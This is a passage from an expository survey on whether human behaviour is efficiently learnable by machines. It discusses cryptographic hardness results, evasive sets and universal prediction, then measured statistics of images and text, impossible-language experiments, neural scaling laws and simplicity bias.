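These studies supply neat and consistent steps, which people often don't. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) tests examples that take the steps in different orders. Its transformers learned parities of up to 90 out of 100 bits. When all examples used the same order, the number of examples the transformers needed hardly depended on how many bits were relevant. With mixed orders, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of relevant bits, which is still far better than having no steps.

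Seeing the steps helps with much more than parity. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, consider programs that repeatedly apply one fixed rule, each time adding a symbol to their output. They describe a class of rules that can express any computation, yet that a learner can learn efficiently if it sees every symbol. The number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the number of steps. Even a pseudorandom function is learnable under these conditions, because a full record of the calculation reveals the key.

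### What critics have to show about behaviour

Guerzhoy argues against the Ingenia theorem by pointing to structure in situations, such as natural images, and in behaviour, such as chess moves. The results for parities and small networks show that some targets are hard to learn even on uniform bits or Gaussian inputs, which are far simpler than anything people encounter. Structure in the situations is therefore not enough to make learning tractable, so a critic who wants to show that human data is tractable also has to address how behaviour depends on the situation.

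These theorems alone don't show that human behaviour is hard to learn, because each one lets something vary, whether the hidden set, the key, the weights or the inputs. If the target is fixed and has an efficient program, a learner with that program hard-coded still succeeds. To apply the theorems to people, a defender would have to argue that human behaviour resembles a typical member of one of the hard families, for example because people regularly compute something like a parity of many hidden bits.

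Human behaviour also seems to have the helpful kinds of structure. A partial understanding of what people do usually gives partly correct predictions. Someone who knows only which words are common can guess the next word of a sentence better than chance, and someone who also knows some grammar can do better. People also write down easier cases and intermediate steps in textbooks, worked solutions and explanations to one another. Whether Dr. Ingenia's samples would contain such steps depends on what counts as behaviour, but real engineers can ask for them.

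But people can't list the steps they take to recognise a face or find a remark rude, so for such abilities the learner has only the answers. The network that learned to classify the ImageNet photographs in 2012 also had only answers, so that target must have had enough easy first steps of its own. Nobody has proved that the same is true of the rest of human behaviour.

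## Is data that is produced efficiently also learnable efficiently?

People recognise a face in a fraction of a second, which suggests a short argument that human data must be learnable. Brains are physical systems of limited size, so they can't carry out computations that take exponential time. Some efficient program could therefore produce the same behaviour, which makes the human data distribution samplable. An efficient learner should then be able to find such a program from enough samples.

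The early steps are plausible. In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao (2010) also argues from the strong Church–Turing thesis that we may as well assume any real source of independent examples is samplable. But the last step is wrong if one-way functions exist.

### A cheap source that no learner can imitate

In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (1994), Kearns, Mansour and colleagues studied learners that see only the outputs of an unknown source and must build a program with similar outputs. They proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can do this for every source that a small circuit can run.

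Kearns and colleagues build their hard sources from a pseudorandom function with a secret key. The source picks a random string x of n bits, applies the function to it, and outputs x followed by the n-bit result. This is fast for anyone with the key. They score an imitation by the number of extra bits per output needed to encode the source's outputs with a code designed for the imitation. For n = 100, a program that outputs 200 coin flips scores 100 extra bits. If a learner's program scored 5, at least one in about 16,000 of its outputs would be a correct pair that the learner had never seen. Guessing the result for a new x succeeds once in 10^30 attempts, so such a program would let an observer without the key tell the function from a random one.

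The argument from brains relies on the general principle that data produced efficiently can also be learned efficiently. A family of keys on which every efficient learner fails refutes that principle, even though any single key, like any fixed distribution, can be built into a learner. The principle fails because running a process is a different task from working out the process from its outputs.

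Imitating a source is also, in general, at least as hard as labelling. Xiao illustrates the two tasks with composing like Beethoven and predicting which pieces a particular listener will enjoy. An efficient method for imitating every samplable source would yield an efficient learner for all small circuits on samplable inputs.

But some efficient sources are easy to learn. Kearns and colleagues gave a learner for sources that flip hidden fair coins and output several bits, each the OR of a few coins. An output bit is 0 only if all its coins are 0. Suppose two output bits are each 0 in 1/8 of samples, and both are 0 at once in 1/32. Then each depends on three coins and the two together depend on five, so they share one coin. The learner reconstructs the whole circuit from many such comparisons. It can do this because the circuit's wiring affects simple frequencies in the output, while an efficient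 observer can find no pattern in the output of a pseudorandom function.

### Evasive sets

Knowing that the inputs are samplable can still make particular concept classes easier to learn. In *samplable PAC learning*, the learner has to succeed for every target in the class, but only on input distributions that a polynomial-size circuit can produce from random bits. The learner doesn't know the circuit. Blanc and colleagues consider standard PAC learning too demanding because it also includes distributions that no efficient program can sample. They quote the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's view that "real life is not so adversarial that it would solve intractable problems" just to trouble us.

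To measure the difference, they introduced *evasive sets*, which are large sets of strings that small circuits can produce only rarely. Any circuit can have a few members of a set built into it, so the definition ignores those. A distribution *misses* a set H if we can remove k strings from H so that the probability of drawing any of the others is below ε. H is evasive if every distribution that a circuit of size s can produce misses it, with k not much larger than s.

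Random choice produces such sets. Take strings of 100 bits and put each one into H with probability 2^(−50), which gives H about 10^15 members. Now consider one particular source. At most k strings can have a probability of 1/k or more, and we set those aside. The source spreads its remaining probability over many strings, each with only a tiny chance of being in H, so little of it is likely to fall inside H. Blanc and colleagues prove that the probability of ε or more falling inside is at most

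e^(−εk/6).

Fewer than e^18,000 circuits with 1,000 gates could serve as sources of 100-bit strings. With ε at 1% and k at 11 million, each circuit's chance of hitting H is at most about e^(−18,333), so there is almost no chance that any of them does. Each source can concentrate on at most 11 million of the 10^15 members, and it produces the others less than 1% of the time.

### Learning by memorising

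Suppose the concept class contains every rule that labels the members of H in some way and labels everything else 0. Its VC dimension is the size of H. By the no-free-lunch theorem, for any learner given 500 trillion examples, there is a distribution on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error of 1/8 or more.

On samplable distributions, a learner can simply store the label of every string it sees and answer 0 for all the others. It is then wrong only on members of H that it hasn't seen. Outside the k strings that the source favours, these contribute less than ε to the error. A favoured string of probability p contributes p × (1 − p)^m, since (1 − p)^m is the chance that it is missing from m examples. This product is never more than 1/(em), where e is about 2.718, so the expected error is at most

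ε + k/(em).

With the same values of k and ε, about 405 million examples reduce this to 2%. The gap between the two models grows exponentially with the length of the strings. The result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, and it shows that a class with a huge VC dimension isn't always hard to learn from data that an efficient process could produce.

However, the learner discovers nothing about the rule. It succeeds by memorising, because an efficient source has to keep repeating the same few members of H. People constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before, so a learner of human behaviour couldn't get far by memorising.

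For some classes, the difficulty of learning depends on the size of the circuit that produces the inputs. For any s, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of functions on n-bit inputs that is easy to learn when that circuit has s gates, but needs exponentially many examples when it has about s × n × log s gates. With 1,000 gates and 100-bit inputs, the larger circuit has around a million gates, ignoring a constant factor. To tell whether a class like this is easy to learn from human data, one would have to know how large a circuit it takes to imitate the output of brains, not only that brains are efficient.

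### The same gap for small circuits

Most rules in these classes have no small circuit, so they are unrealistic models of what a brain could compute. Blanc and colleagues therefore also consider a rule that labels each string in H with the output of a pseudorandom function and every other string with 0. This rule has a small circuit if checking membership in H is easy. Learning it is as hard as learning the pseudorandom function when the inputs are spread evenly over H, but memorising works as before when an efficient program has to produce the inputs.

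This version assumes that one-way functions exist, which provides the pseudorandom function. It also assumes that some evasive set is *explicit*, meaning that a small circuit can recognise its members although no small circuit can produce more than a few of them. Proving this second assumption would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a fast algorithm can draw nearly uniform samples from the strings that a given circuit accepts, so no explicit set could be evasive.

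Blanc and colleagues show that both assumptions hold if every program can consult a huge shared table of random bits. Let a 100-bit string x belong to H if the roughly 50 table entries assigned to x are all 1. Checking whether x is in H takes about 50 lookups, but finding a member of H takes about 10^15 attempts, because the entries for one string contain no information about those for another. Real programs have no such table, so this result is evidence for the assumptions but not a proof.

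Even with these results, efficient production doesn't imply efficient learnability. A pseudorandom function that is never switched off is hard to learn even on uniform bits, which are trivial to sample. The distributions behind the Ingenia theorem can also be sampled efficiently, so the theorem still holds when data must be produced efficiently. Blanc and colleagues regard samplability as a baseline that real data meets, and call for a better understanding of what further structure real data has.

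### If one-way functions do not exist

All the hard sources above rely on cryptography, and *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1993) explains why. It shows how to build cryptographic tools from any class whose typical members are hard to learn on samplable inputs.

Suppose 100 random bits are enough to pick a rule from some class, and no efficient learner can predict the labels of a typical rule noticeably better than chance. A generator can then turn 15,100 random bits into 15,150 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. It uses 100 bits to pick a rule and the rest as 150 inputs of 100 bits each, then outputs the inputs followed by their 150 labels. A successful test would have to detect something about at least one of the labels, and a learner could use that test to predict the label from the examples before it noticeably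 better than chance.

A procedure that stretches random bits in this way is a *pseudorandom generator*, and every pseudorandom generator is also a one-way function. A related construction builds one-way functions from classes that are merely hard to predict with high accuracy. So if one-way functions do not exist, learners can predict typical rules accurately on every samplable distribution. Data that is produced efficiently would then also be learnable efficiently, at least when the target rule is drawn at random from a stated distribution.

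### Predicting every efficient source

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, dropped the restriction to typical targets by making a stronger assumption. They assume that NP is easy on average, meaning that fast algorithms solve most instances of any NP problem when an efficient program draws the instances. (A somewhat weaker assumption is enough for their proof.)

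Hirahara and Nanashima started from a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting any sequence that a program can generate. The method gives more weight to continuations that short programs could have produced. No algorithm can run it exactly, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every string. Their version uses only programs that finish within t steps. If NP is easy on average, their predictor runs in time polynomial in t and works for every sequence that a program of s bits can generate in that time. At nearly all positions, the probabilities it gives for the next symbol are close to the true ones.

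The symbols don't have to be independent of one another, which matters for human data because what people say depends on what they said before. The number of symbols needed grows in proportion to the program's length, s bits. Ignoring a constant, one version of the method needs s/(ε²δ) symbols for its probabilities to be within ε of the true ones at all but a fraction δ of positions. For a program of a million bits, with ε and δ both at 10%, that is a billion symbols.

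Under this assumption, anything an efficient program can produce would be efficiently predictable. But the same assumption rules out one-way functions, which most modern encryption needs.

Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models produced a proof in October 2026 that the exponential time hypothesis is false. This proof does not establish the assumption. The hypothesis states that SAT with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. A method that takes 2^√n steps would refute it, but would still need about 10^30 steps for 10,000 variables. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, but refuting the hypothesis does not establish that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer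 science?*).

Hirahara and Nanashima also proved, without relying on any assumption, that an efficient predictor for a sequence exists exactly when efficient programs can compress the sequence almost to its *entropy*. Entropy is roughly the average number of bits that an observer with unlimited computing power would need to record the sequence. The programs compress it in short blocks, using the earlier blocks to encode the next. The theorem covers prediction of one bit at a time to any fixed accuracy. Hirahara and Nanashima connect it to Blier and Ollivier's 2018 finding that deep networks compress their training data very well. They also describe a single predictor that succeeds whenever any efficient predictor does, though, like Nakkiran's universal learner, it may be too slow to use.

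It is hard to test whether human data is learnable by compressing it and comparing the result with its entropy, because the entropy is itself hard to determine. When a compressor stops improving, the remaining bits may be random, or they may come from a hidden process with a short program. If one-way functions exist, no efficient test can always tell the two apart.

### Models that treat hidden processes as chance

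Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a fresh seed of 128 random bits to 1,000 bits each time it runs. Its outputs have at most 128 bits of entropy. Fortnow (2026) proved in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that if an efficient model fits these outputs at least as well as coin flips do, the model must itself be almost identical to coin flips.

The models in this theorem are programs that can compute the probability of any string. Language models fit this description, because they assign a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text. A model that gives the string x the probability μ(x) needs about

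log₂(1/μ(x))

bits to encode it. On truly random strings of 1,000 bits, no model can average fewer than 1,000 bits, and only coin flips achieve that average. If a model needed noticeably fewer bits for the generator's outputs than for random strings, its code lengths would distinguish the two, which the generator's security rules out. So a model that averages 1,000 bits or fewer on the outputs must average almost exactly 1,000 on random strings, and is therefore close to coin flips. The full proof also requires that the model never gives a string an absurdly small probability, a condition that Fortnow argues neural networks normally meet.

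Fortnow considers this a strength of machine learning. A model doesn't have to get everything right, so it can treat what it can't compute as random and still capture the rest. For example, if someone's messages contain an encrypted password, a model can treat the password's characters as random and predict the text around them. If a small part of human behaviour is infeasible to learn, that doesn't make the rest infeasible to learn.

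However, the theorem describes the best efficient model, which a learner may be unable to find. Fortnow's example uses a cipher such as AES, a widely used encryption standard, with the same secret key every time. The data consists of pairs, each containing an encrypted block and the original block, both 128 bits long. A model with the key built in needs only 128 bits to describe each pair, because it can compute the original from the encrypted block, while a learner that can't find the key needs about 256.

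Whether the secret stays the same matters a great deal to the dispute about human-like AI. If every output uses a fresh seed, no efficient program can predict it, so a learner that treats the outputs as random does as well as possible. If the key is fixed, a much better program exists, but the learner fails to find it. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program for human behaviour exists and claim that nobody can feasibly find it. Anyone defending that claim would need to identify something in human behaviour that works like a fixed key.

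Fortnow's theorem doesn't cover programs that can produce strings but can't compute their probabilities. The pseudorandom generator is such a program, and it imitates its own outputs perfectly. Kearns and colleagues describe a source that a learner can imitate closely without being able to compute the probabilities of its outputs. Each output is a number that conceals the result of a biased coin flip, which no efficient observer can recover under a standard cryptographic assumption. A learner can store the numbers it has seen and multiply them by random squares, which disguises them without changing the concealed results. The new numbers conceal heads and tails in nearly the right proportion, although the learner can't tell which result any of them conceals.

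In 2022 Fortnow observed that many of the benefits people had expected from P = NP were arriving while encryption remained secure, and called such a world "Optiland". If we live in Optiland, much of the data people care about must differ from a cipher's output in ways that learners can exploit.

### Does simple physics make data learnable?

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) trace the difference to physics. They argue that natural data tends to follow exceptionally simple probability distributions, and that neural networks are well suited to these. In many physical systems, the probability of a state depends on its energy, which is a polynomial whose terms each involve only a few variables. Interactions are also mostly local, and the same laws hold everywhere.

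These properties greatly reduce how much a learner has to find out. For black-and-white images of 1,000 pixels, an arbitrary distribution takes about 10^301 numbers to specify. If every term in the energy involves at most two pixels, 500,500 numbers are enough. If only neighbouring pixels interact, about 3,000 are enough. If one rule also applies to every pixel and another to every pair of neighbours, two are enough. Lin and colleagues also showed that a network of fixed size can approximate any given polynomial closely. They argue that deep networks succeed because many natural processes build complicated things from simpler ones in stages.

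But simple laws can also generate data that is infeasible to learn from. The chips that run AES obey the same physics as everything else. Even energies with at most two variables per term are enough to describe them. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and let

E = xy − 2xz − 2yz + 3z.

This is 0 if z is the AND of x and y, and at least 1 if it isn't. The expression 1 − x − z + 2xz does the same for NOT. Adding such expressions for all the gates of a circuit gives an energy that is lowest exactly when every gate's output is correct. At a low enough temperature, a system with this energy is nearly always in a state where every gate's output is correct. If the circuit computes a pseudorandom function and an observer sees only its inputs and outputs, no efficient learner can predict the outputs, even though the energy is as simple as the argument requires.

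The simple description covers all the gates and is lost once most of them are hidden. An observer who saw every intermediate value could work out the circuit much more easily, just as parities are easier to learn when their steps are written down. Human data mostly records situations and behaviour, not the neural activity in between. So the relation between situations and behaviour may be complex even if the physics of the brain is simple.

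*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) raises a different objection, that the functions trained networks compute may not be simple or familiar. Even if they are, someone would still have to explain how low-order polynomials from physics relate to recognising a dog from pixels. On this view, the important question is how networks find functions that work, and researchers should look for the answer in the statistical regularities of the images.

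## What structure has been measured in images, language and other human data?

In the 1990s, Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey state park and measured how brightness varied across the pictures. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* uses their results to argue that networks can learn from photographs because photographs follow very specific distributions. Researchers have also found regularities in text and sound. Human data is therefore far from arbitrary, but it is harder to show that these regularities make learning feasible.

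### Photographs and sounds

One can build any picture by adding up waves of light and dark, from broad ones that span the frame to fine ones only a few pixels wide. The *power spectrum* gives the strength of the waves at each spatial frequency k, which is higher for finer waves. In the park photographs, the power at frequency k was close to

A / k^1.81,

where A is a constant that reflects the overall contrast. Doubling the frequency therefore divides the power by about 3.5. If the brightness of each pixel were independent of all the others, the power would be the same at every frequency.

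Later measurements agree on the form of this law but less on the exponent. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports an exponent near 2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) reports values equivalent to exponents from 1.6 to 3, with a peak at 2.4. The law also held when Ruderman turned every pixel either black or white, which changed the exponent only from 1.81 to 1.80.

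An exponent near 2 means that photographs have much the same statistics after zooming in or out. Ruderman explained this with a model in which shapes, each a single shade of grey, land at random places and later ones partly cover earlier ones. The model reproduces the power law if the sizes of the shapes also follow a power law. But *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) concludes that this covering is neither necessary nor sufficient for a power-law spectrum. Mammograms, for example, also have power-law spectra, usually with larger exponents, although X-rays pass through tissue instead of bouncing off its surface.

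If a forest and a mammogram have similar spectra, the spectrum can't contain much information about what a picture shows. The spectrum depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* argues that these correlations are enough to judge whether two pixels belong to the same object, but that telling a dog from a cat requires correlations among three or more pixels.

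Passing a photograph through a filter, such as one that subtracts each pixel's brightness from its neighbour's, gives a response that is close to zero over most of the picture and large at a few edges. Statisticians measure this sparseness with *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the response divided by the square of its average square. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A filter that gives 0 nine times out of ten, and otherwise +1 or −1 equally often, has a kurtosis of 10. In *Pattern theory*, the mathematician David Mumford hypothesises that the kurtosis is above 3 for every filter that ignores uniform brightness.

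Sounds have similar properties. Richard Voss and John Clarke reported in the 1970s that slow changes in the loudness of speech and music have a power spectrum roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is frequency. In both images and sounds, the responses of different filters also depend on one another, because an edge or a loud syllable tends to activate several filters at once. Dividing each response by the combined strength of its neighbours removes some of this dependence, according to earlier work that *Density Modeling of Images using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (2015) cites.

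### How many numbers describe a photograph?

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but natural photographs may vary in far fewer ways. The *intrinsic dimension* of a data set is the number of coordinates needed to describe this variation. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated it from the distances between similar pictures. If the data fills a surface of dimension d, the number of pictures within distance r of a given picture grows like r^d. In high dimensions, a picture's nearest neighbours are therefore almost equally far away. On a line, the second-nearest neighbour is typically about 2.7 times as far away as the nearest. If the second-nearest is typically only 2.5% farther away, the dimension is about 40.

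Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they estimated 7 to 13. To check the method, they used a network that generates pictures from a list of random numbers and let only ten of those numbers vary. The estimates were around 10.

Other methods give much higher figures. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and says that the method Pope and colleagues used severely underestimates the dimension. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight methods applied to the same pictures of the digit 1 gave estimates from 8 to 85. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*,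 Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) used artificial data with a known dimension of 70. One established method gave 22.8 because the samples differed in overall strength, as photographs differ in contrast. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, so 152 dimensions would be a much smaller reduction than the original figures suggest.

Lower intrinsic dimension does seem to make learning easier, even if the exact estimates are uncertain. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell artificial pictures of two dog breeds apart. The networks needed more examples when the pictures' intrinsic dimension was higher, while the number of pixels made little difference. The trend was similar but less regular on real photographs.

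Still, low dimension can't be the whole explanation. The general bounds that Pope and colleagues cite on the number of training examples grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. Distinguishing only two positions along each coordinate gives about 67 million combinations in 26 dimensions and about 9 trillion in 43. ImageNet has roughly 1.3 million training pictures. Small networks can also be hard to learn even when all the inputs lie on a single curve.

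### Words, letters and distance

*Zipf's law* states that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the most common word is about twice as frequent as the second most common. In the Brown Corpus, a sample of about a million words of American English from the 1960s, "the" makes up about 7% of the words, "of" 3.6% and "and" 2.8%. The law depends only on how often each word occurs, so a book that follows it would still do so if all its words were shuffled.

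In 1951, Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is by having people guess a text letter by letter. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information. Shannon estimated that a character carries only 0.6 to 1.3 bits for someone who has seen the previous 100. At one bit per character, there are about 10^30 typical texts of 100 characters, out of 10^143 possible strings.

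Language models make the same kind of prediction, but assign a probability to every possible continuation. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a model that needs 3.7 bits per token on average, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.77 bits per character for books and 0.74 for prose by GPT-5, using a method that counts which characters follow which strings, without a language model.

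Shannon thought that the number of bits needed to encode the next character of English levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, gave four language models longer and longer stretches of text and found that for web pages the number was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters. Poems took more bits per character, but for them the number seemed to level off.

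Scheibner and colleagues also measured distant dependence without a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a distance d. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that one character reveals about the other. It drops quickly over the first five to ten characters, but over long distances in web text it is proportional to

d^(−0.12).

A tenfold increase in the distance between two characters reduces their mutual information by only about a quarter. If each character depended only on the few before it, the mutual information would fall exponentially. If it halved every ten characters, for example, almost none would remain after 1,000. The mutual information between distant characters is small, however, and in Wikipedia articles it seems to fall faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

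Low entropy alone doesn't make text learnable, since the outputs of a pseudorandom generator also have low entropy. The figures from language models are stronger evidence because they are code lengths that efficient learners have achieved. A model that encodes text in 1.2 bits per character instead of 4.75 has achieved about three quarters of the largest possible saving, and any structure it has missed could save at most another 1.2 bits per character. Those remaining bits can matter a great deal, because the answer to a difficult question may be a single word in a long and otherwise predictable reply.

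Text also bears on the dispute about human-like AI more directly than photographs do, because each word is something a person did in the situation set up by the words before it. A photograph records only a situation, and its statistics don't determine how people respond to it.

### The same network with random labels

One way to test whether structure in the data explains learning is to destroy that structure and keep the learner the same. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. A network with 1.6 million weights learned to label every training photograph correctly and got 86% of new ones right. When Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the network again with the same settings, it still fitted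 every training label, and training took only a small factor longer. Its accuracy on new photographs was 9.8%, about the same as guessing.

The network can evidently memorise a whole training set, so its success on the real labels must depend partly on how those labels relate to the pictures. But the experiment doesn't show which features of that relation matter, because no learner can predict random labels.

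A more informative comparison in the same paper is between a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, and a fully connected network with slightly more weights. Both fitted the real training labels perfectly, but the fully connected network got only 52% of new photographs right, 33 percentage points below the convolutional one. A fully connected network starts with random weights and treats all pixels alike, so rearranging the pixels in the same way in every photograph would make no difference to its accuracy on average. The two networks differ in other ways too, but much of the gap probably comes from the convolutional network having a bias that fits how photographs are laid out.

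Networks trained on images with random labels also learn some of the structure of the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that this training can either help or hinder a network when it later learns real labels, depending on the conditions.

### Scrambled English

In a similar experiment with language, Kallini and colleagues (2024, *Mission: Impossible Language Models*) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on English and on artificially altered versions of it. They were testing a claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn languages no human could acquire as easily as they learn real ones, and so reveal nothing about human language. GPT-2 learned the altered versions less well than English.

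In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models. They measured *perplexity*, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as, roughly, a number of equally likely options. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for a matching version of ordinary English.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
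|---|---|---|---|
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| A fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| A new random shuffle for each sentence | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Reversed order from some point on | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb endings moved four words later | 33% | 13% | 1% |

A new random shuffle adds randomness that no learner could predict, so it unavoidably raises perplexity. Anyone who knows a fixed shuffle can undo it, so a perfect predictor would need exactly as many bits per sentence as for ordinary English. GPT-2 needed about 0.66 bits more per token with the fixed shuffle. This difference must come from the learner, whose bias suits normal word order better than the shuffled order.

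But GPT-2 learned much of the scrambled language. Its perplexity was 37, compared with 23 for ordinary English, while guessing uniformly from its vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000. Normal word order makes learning easier, but GPT-2 doesn't depend on it. The difference was smaller for the larger models, though this may not be due to their size. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, so those models only had to learn the scrambling.

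Researchers disagree about how general the original finding is. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also reports that models learn impossible languages less well. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the test to other languages and found that GPT-2 largely, but not perfectly, separates real languages from impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested nine languages and concluded that the models do not make this distinction. According to *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), the altered languages that models learn poorly are simply more complex or random, and models learn several other altered languages easily.

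There are also objections to the design. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the experiment lacks languages whose rules depend on phrases, which would be the proper comparison for rules that depend on counting words. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, object that most of these studies measure perplexity or speed of learning instead of testing grammatical abilities directly. These objections matter more for linguistics than for tractability, where it is enough that the same learner does better on some arrangements of the same information than on others.

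### Data built in levels

Sentences are made of phrases, which are made of words, and pictures are similarly made of objects, parts and edges. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied a simple model of such data, the *random hierarchy model*. To produce an example, the model replaces a class label with one of m possible groups of s symbols, then replaces each symbol with one of its own m groups, and so on for L levels. The replacement rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and no group stands for two different symbols. The learner sees only the final s^L symbols and must work out the label.

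Based on experiments and an informal argument, they estimated that a deep network needs a number of examples proportional to

m^L,

while a shallow one needs about m^(s^L). Suppose that m is 8, s is 2 and L is 4. The inputs are then 16 symbols long, and each class contains 8^15, or about 35 trillion, different inputs. Leaving out constant factors, a deep network needs 8^4 = 4,096 examples and a shallow one 8^16, or about 280 trillion. Because 8 is the cube of 2, the requirement for the deep network is the cube of the input length. It therefore grows polynomially.

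The deep network's advantage comes from synonyms, which are groups that stand for the same symbol. Synonyms have the same correlation with the label, so a learner can recognise them as equivalent and replace them with one symbol. This removes one level, and the learner can repeat the step on the remaining levels.

A hierarchy of levels is not enough to make a function easy to learn. The parity of 64 bits also has this form, since a string is even if its two halves have the same parity, and the same rule applies to each half. With m and s both equal to 2 and six levels, the formula gives only 2^6 = 64 examples. But no group of bits smaller than the whole string is correlated with the parity, so a learner that looks for synonyms has no correlations to use. In the random hierarchy model, the random choice of rules normally creates these correlations. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models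 and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) states that hierarchical functions that don't meet a suitable condition can be hard even for deep networks.

### Predicting how fast a model learns

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went from artificial data to real text. Their theory predicts how quickly a language model improves with more data, using only two properties of the text:

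- The correlation between tokens n places apart falls like n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its final value like n^(−γ).

With P training tokens, chance fluctuations in the measured correlations have a size of about 1/√P. A model can't use a correlation weaker than that, so it can look back only about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. Putting this distance into the second law gives the part of the model's error that more data could remove. It falls like

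P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. Halving the removable error therefore takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 140 times as much for the articles. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on each collection, the learning curves matched these predictions well.

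This is some of the most direct evidence that measurable structure governs learning. It covers distances of a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for the far larger data sets and longer texts used in industry. They also note that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found similar learning curves on artificial data without power laws, so such curves can have other causes.

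Cagnetta and colleagues assume that once a model has enough data to detect correlations over a given distance, it quickly learns to make good use of all the text within that distance. They expect this to fail for shallow networks, but their measurements support it for deep ones. Someone who believes that human data is intractable would doubt this assumption. The theory predicts how fast networks learn from text that they can learn from, but it doesn't explain why they can learn from it.

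### A shared preference for simplicity

Micah Goldblum and colleagues offered a more general explanation in a 2024 position paper. The no-free-lunch theorems weight all possible labellings equally, and nearly all of those labellings have high *Kolmogorov complexity*, meaning that no short program can produce them. Real data sets tend to have low complexity, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased towards low complexity. In their experiments, networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and language models tended to generate simple sequences even with random weights. If data and learners are both biased towards simplicity, one general learner can succeed in many fields.

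Simplicity does come with a guarantee of sorts. Suppose that we fix a programming language in advance, in which no program is the beginning of another. If a program of b bits then fits m random examples perfectly, with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

(b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A program of 20,000 bits that fits a million examples has an error of at most 1.4%, with 95% confidence. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that bounds of this type are only useful if a short program in the chosen language fits the data. This is an assumption about the data, and calling short programs simple doesn't justify it. They know of no theorem that does for single models what the VC dimension does for whole classes.

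Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the assumption might hold because the world is simple, or because people make data simple by the way they collect and organise it. They also consider that the preference may suit only some fields, citing Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but less suitable for tables of data. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* gives an example of why image collections are easy. They contain few pictures halfway between a cat and a dog, so most examples are far from the boundary that the network has to find.

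Low Kolmogorov complexity also isn't enough to make learning fast, because pseudorandom functions have short programs. The formula guarantees that a short program that fits the data will have a small error, but it doesn't limit the time needed to find one. Goldblum and colleagues' argument therefore needs a kind of simplicity that efficient learners can detect.

### Hard data with the same statistics

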